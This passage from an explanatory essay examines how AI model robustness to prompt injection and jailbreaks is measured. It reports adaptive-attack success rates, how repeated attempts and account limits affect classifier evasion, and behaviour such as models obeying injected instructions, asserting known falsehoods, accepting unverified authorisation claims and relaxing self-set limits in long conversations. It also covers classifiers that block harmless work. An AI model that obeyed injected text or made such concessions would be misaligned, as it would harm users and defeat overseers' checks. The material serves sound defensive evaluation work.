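|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.6%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

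Without the probes, the stronger coding attacker never succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself. A separate classifier, which looks for cyberattacks, diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Opus 4.8 must therefore have followed the injected instructions nearly nine times in ten. In the fixed test, the same model followed injected instructions once in 1,653 runs, a rate more than a thousand times lower, though the scenarios differ.

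A fixed test averages over the contexts someone collected, while Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns the best context of a given length. Suppose a tester gives the naive model of the running example 1,000 contexts, of which 990 contain five callous demonstrations and ten contain fourteen. The model would answer as the persona in about 0.6% of them, but a sender who supplied twenty demonstrations would get the persona 99.8% of the time.

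An adaptive attacker gets closer to finding the most effective context, but its success rate is still only a lower bound on that context's success rate. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 of the stronger attacker's requests directly without failing, so its failure rate against similar attacks is probably below about 0.1%. This is weak evidence about attacks optimised against Fable 5.1, because Gray Swan trained at least the first attacker on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged. The classifier may also have diverted the most dangerous requests, which would leave them out of the 2,826.

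The same problem affects tests that find no successful attacks at all. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for Claude Code, and it worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. PromptArmor, a security vendor, describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, every other known benchmark would have put that model's failure rate at zero.

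Developers have known about this for some time. Google DeepMind (2025) found that several standard defences did well against basic, non-adaptive attacks, so it designed its tests around attackers that adapt. Anthropic considers its adaptive tests deliberately generous to the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

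### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October finding that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside material. At the resulting failure rate of 2.87%, 24 independent hidden attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success. In August, the direct and hidden failure rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 0.05% and 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure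 the chance of a breach in real use.

Real attempts are not independent. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

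The growth is slower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, as Bayoumi and colleagues' results also suggested. At the extreme, attacks might always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest. The success rate would then be 1% regardless of the number of attempts.

Fable 5.1's results fall between that extreme and what independent attempts would produce. With probes, the first coding attacker succeeded in 2.1% of attempts. If that rate had applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 39 of the 40, but they broke 18. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters but protected only two more scenarios. A sender who needs to succeed only once therefore had to make more attempts, but the probes seldom prevented that one success.

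### Jailbreaks and long conversations

Skilled people attacking a model over many hours also adapt. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks. Its testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request, and got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions ended with a working attack, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 200 harmful or ambiguous questions in conversation and extracted useful information on two.

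OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says the improvement extends to longer runs of work.

Government testers often measure how much effort a jailbreak takes instead of how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain malicious requests. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but every system tested was still vulnerable in some way. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

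The protection is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on these defences, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the progress in defences to companies' effort and investment, not to the models' greater ability. One would expect this if developers are blocking particular kinds of text one at a time, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with their training examples.

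Long conversations remain harder for models than single requests. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, it gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time. In long conversations on these subjects with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% (±14 points). A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, but even twenty independent replies, each harmless 99.3% of the time, would all be harmless in 87% of conversations. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because the long conversations had their own, more detailed criteria. But Anthropic's reviewers also saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

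Adding a system prompt with the safety instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer app raised the rate of appropriate conversations from 60% to 94%. The simulated users followed a script of goals and tactics, so these figures don't show how well the prompt would work against someone who had studied it.

A model's rank can also depend on the length of the test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested leading closed models with single messages and with longer exchanges, and the models ranked differently in the two kinds of test.

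### Did the character change?

Nearly all of these tests record whether the model did something harmful, which it can do without any change of character. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may have mistaken a web page's words for its user's, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Rehberger arranged the agent's surroundings so that an ordinary task had a harmful result, without asking the agent to do anything harmful. That attack could work even on an Assistant whose character is perfectly stable.

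A few of Anthropic's observations bear more directly on persona. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist when someone presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. It also complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts to assert low-harm claims it knew to be false. Both behaviors could be acting, as in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests with historical characters.

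The model also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This is a failure to discount cheap talk, and it doesn't require a change of character either.

A single success rate doesn't reveal the quantities in the log-odds formula, because a persona with a low prior weight and strong evidence can produce the same rate as one with a higher prior weight and weaker evidence. To separate prior weight from evidence, a tester would have to vary the amount of context, as Bigelow and colleagues did, and then ask about unrelated subjects, as Berczi and colleagues did. Switching off the safeguards around the model would also help, since a blocked reply doesn't show which character wrote it.

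### Defences outside the model's inference

That last point is an advantage for preventing harm. Even if a manipulator has raised a persona's posterior to 99.8% and the model writes a harmful answer, a separate classifier can still stop the answer before it reaches the user. If the classifier reads only the answer, the manipulator's demonstrations can't influence it directly, but it may lack the context to judge an ambiguous reply.

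Repeated attempts can still get past such a classifier. If it misses 1% of harmful answers, a user with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting one through. If the company limits this by closing an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 3% per account, and making 100 attempts would take 34 accounts. OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it assesses as higher risk, and has improved how its safeguards use information from multiple conversations.

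Companies can also restrict access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply to use Mythos.

Restricted permissions work even if every classifier fails. Anthropic points out that any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed to injection. An agent that can read an inbox but can't send anything out can't leak the messages, whatever its character. It also can't reply to them, which makes it less useful.

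Adding a layer of defence can make a product less secure. The cyber classifier was meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but it diverted requests to Opus 4.8, a less robust model, which made the product more vulnerable to injected instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Combining layers worked better for browsing, where none of 1,100 attempts succeeded with both probes and the action classifier switched on. However, the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, not against this combination. Rehberger's attack got past the same kind of protection in Claude Code.

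The best figures for classifiers often apply to a narrow target. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after one jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That rate is for one known technique, and attackers can look for others.

The models themselves now rarely refuse harmless requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.7% of single harmful requests and refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the consumer app's system prompt, it gave harmless replies to 99.5% of the harmful requests and refused about one in 300 of the harmless ones.

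Those tests left out the separate classifiers, which also block some harmless work. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still blocks work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did. It still blocks more than Opus 5 because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model more capable of cyberattacks. Anthropic expects it to keep blocking some harmless requests.
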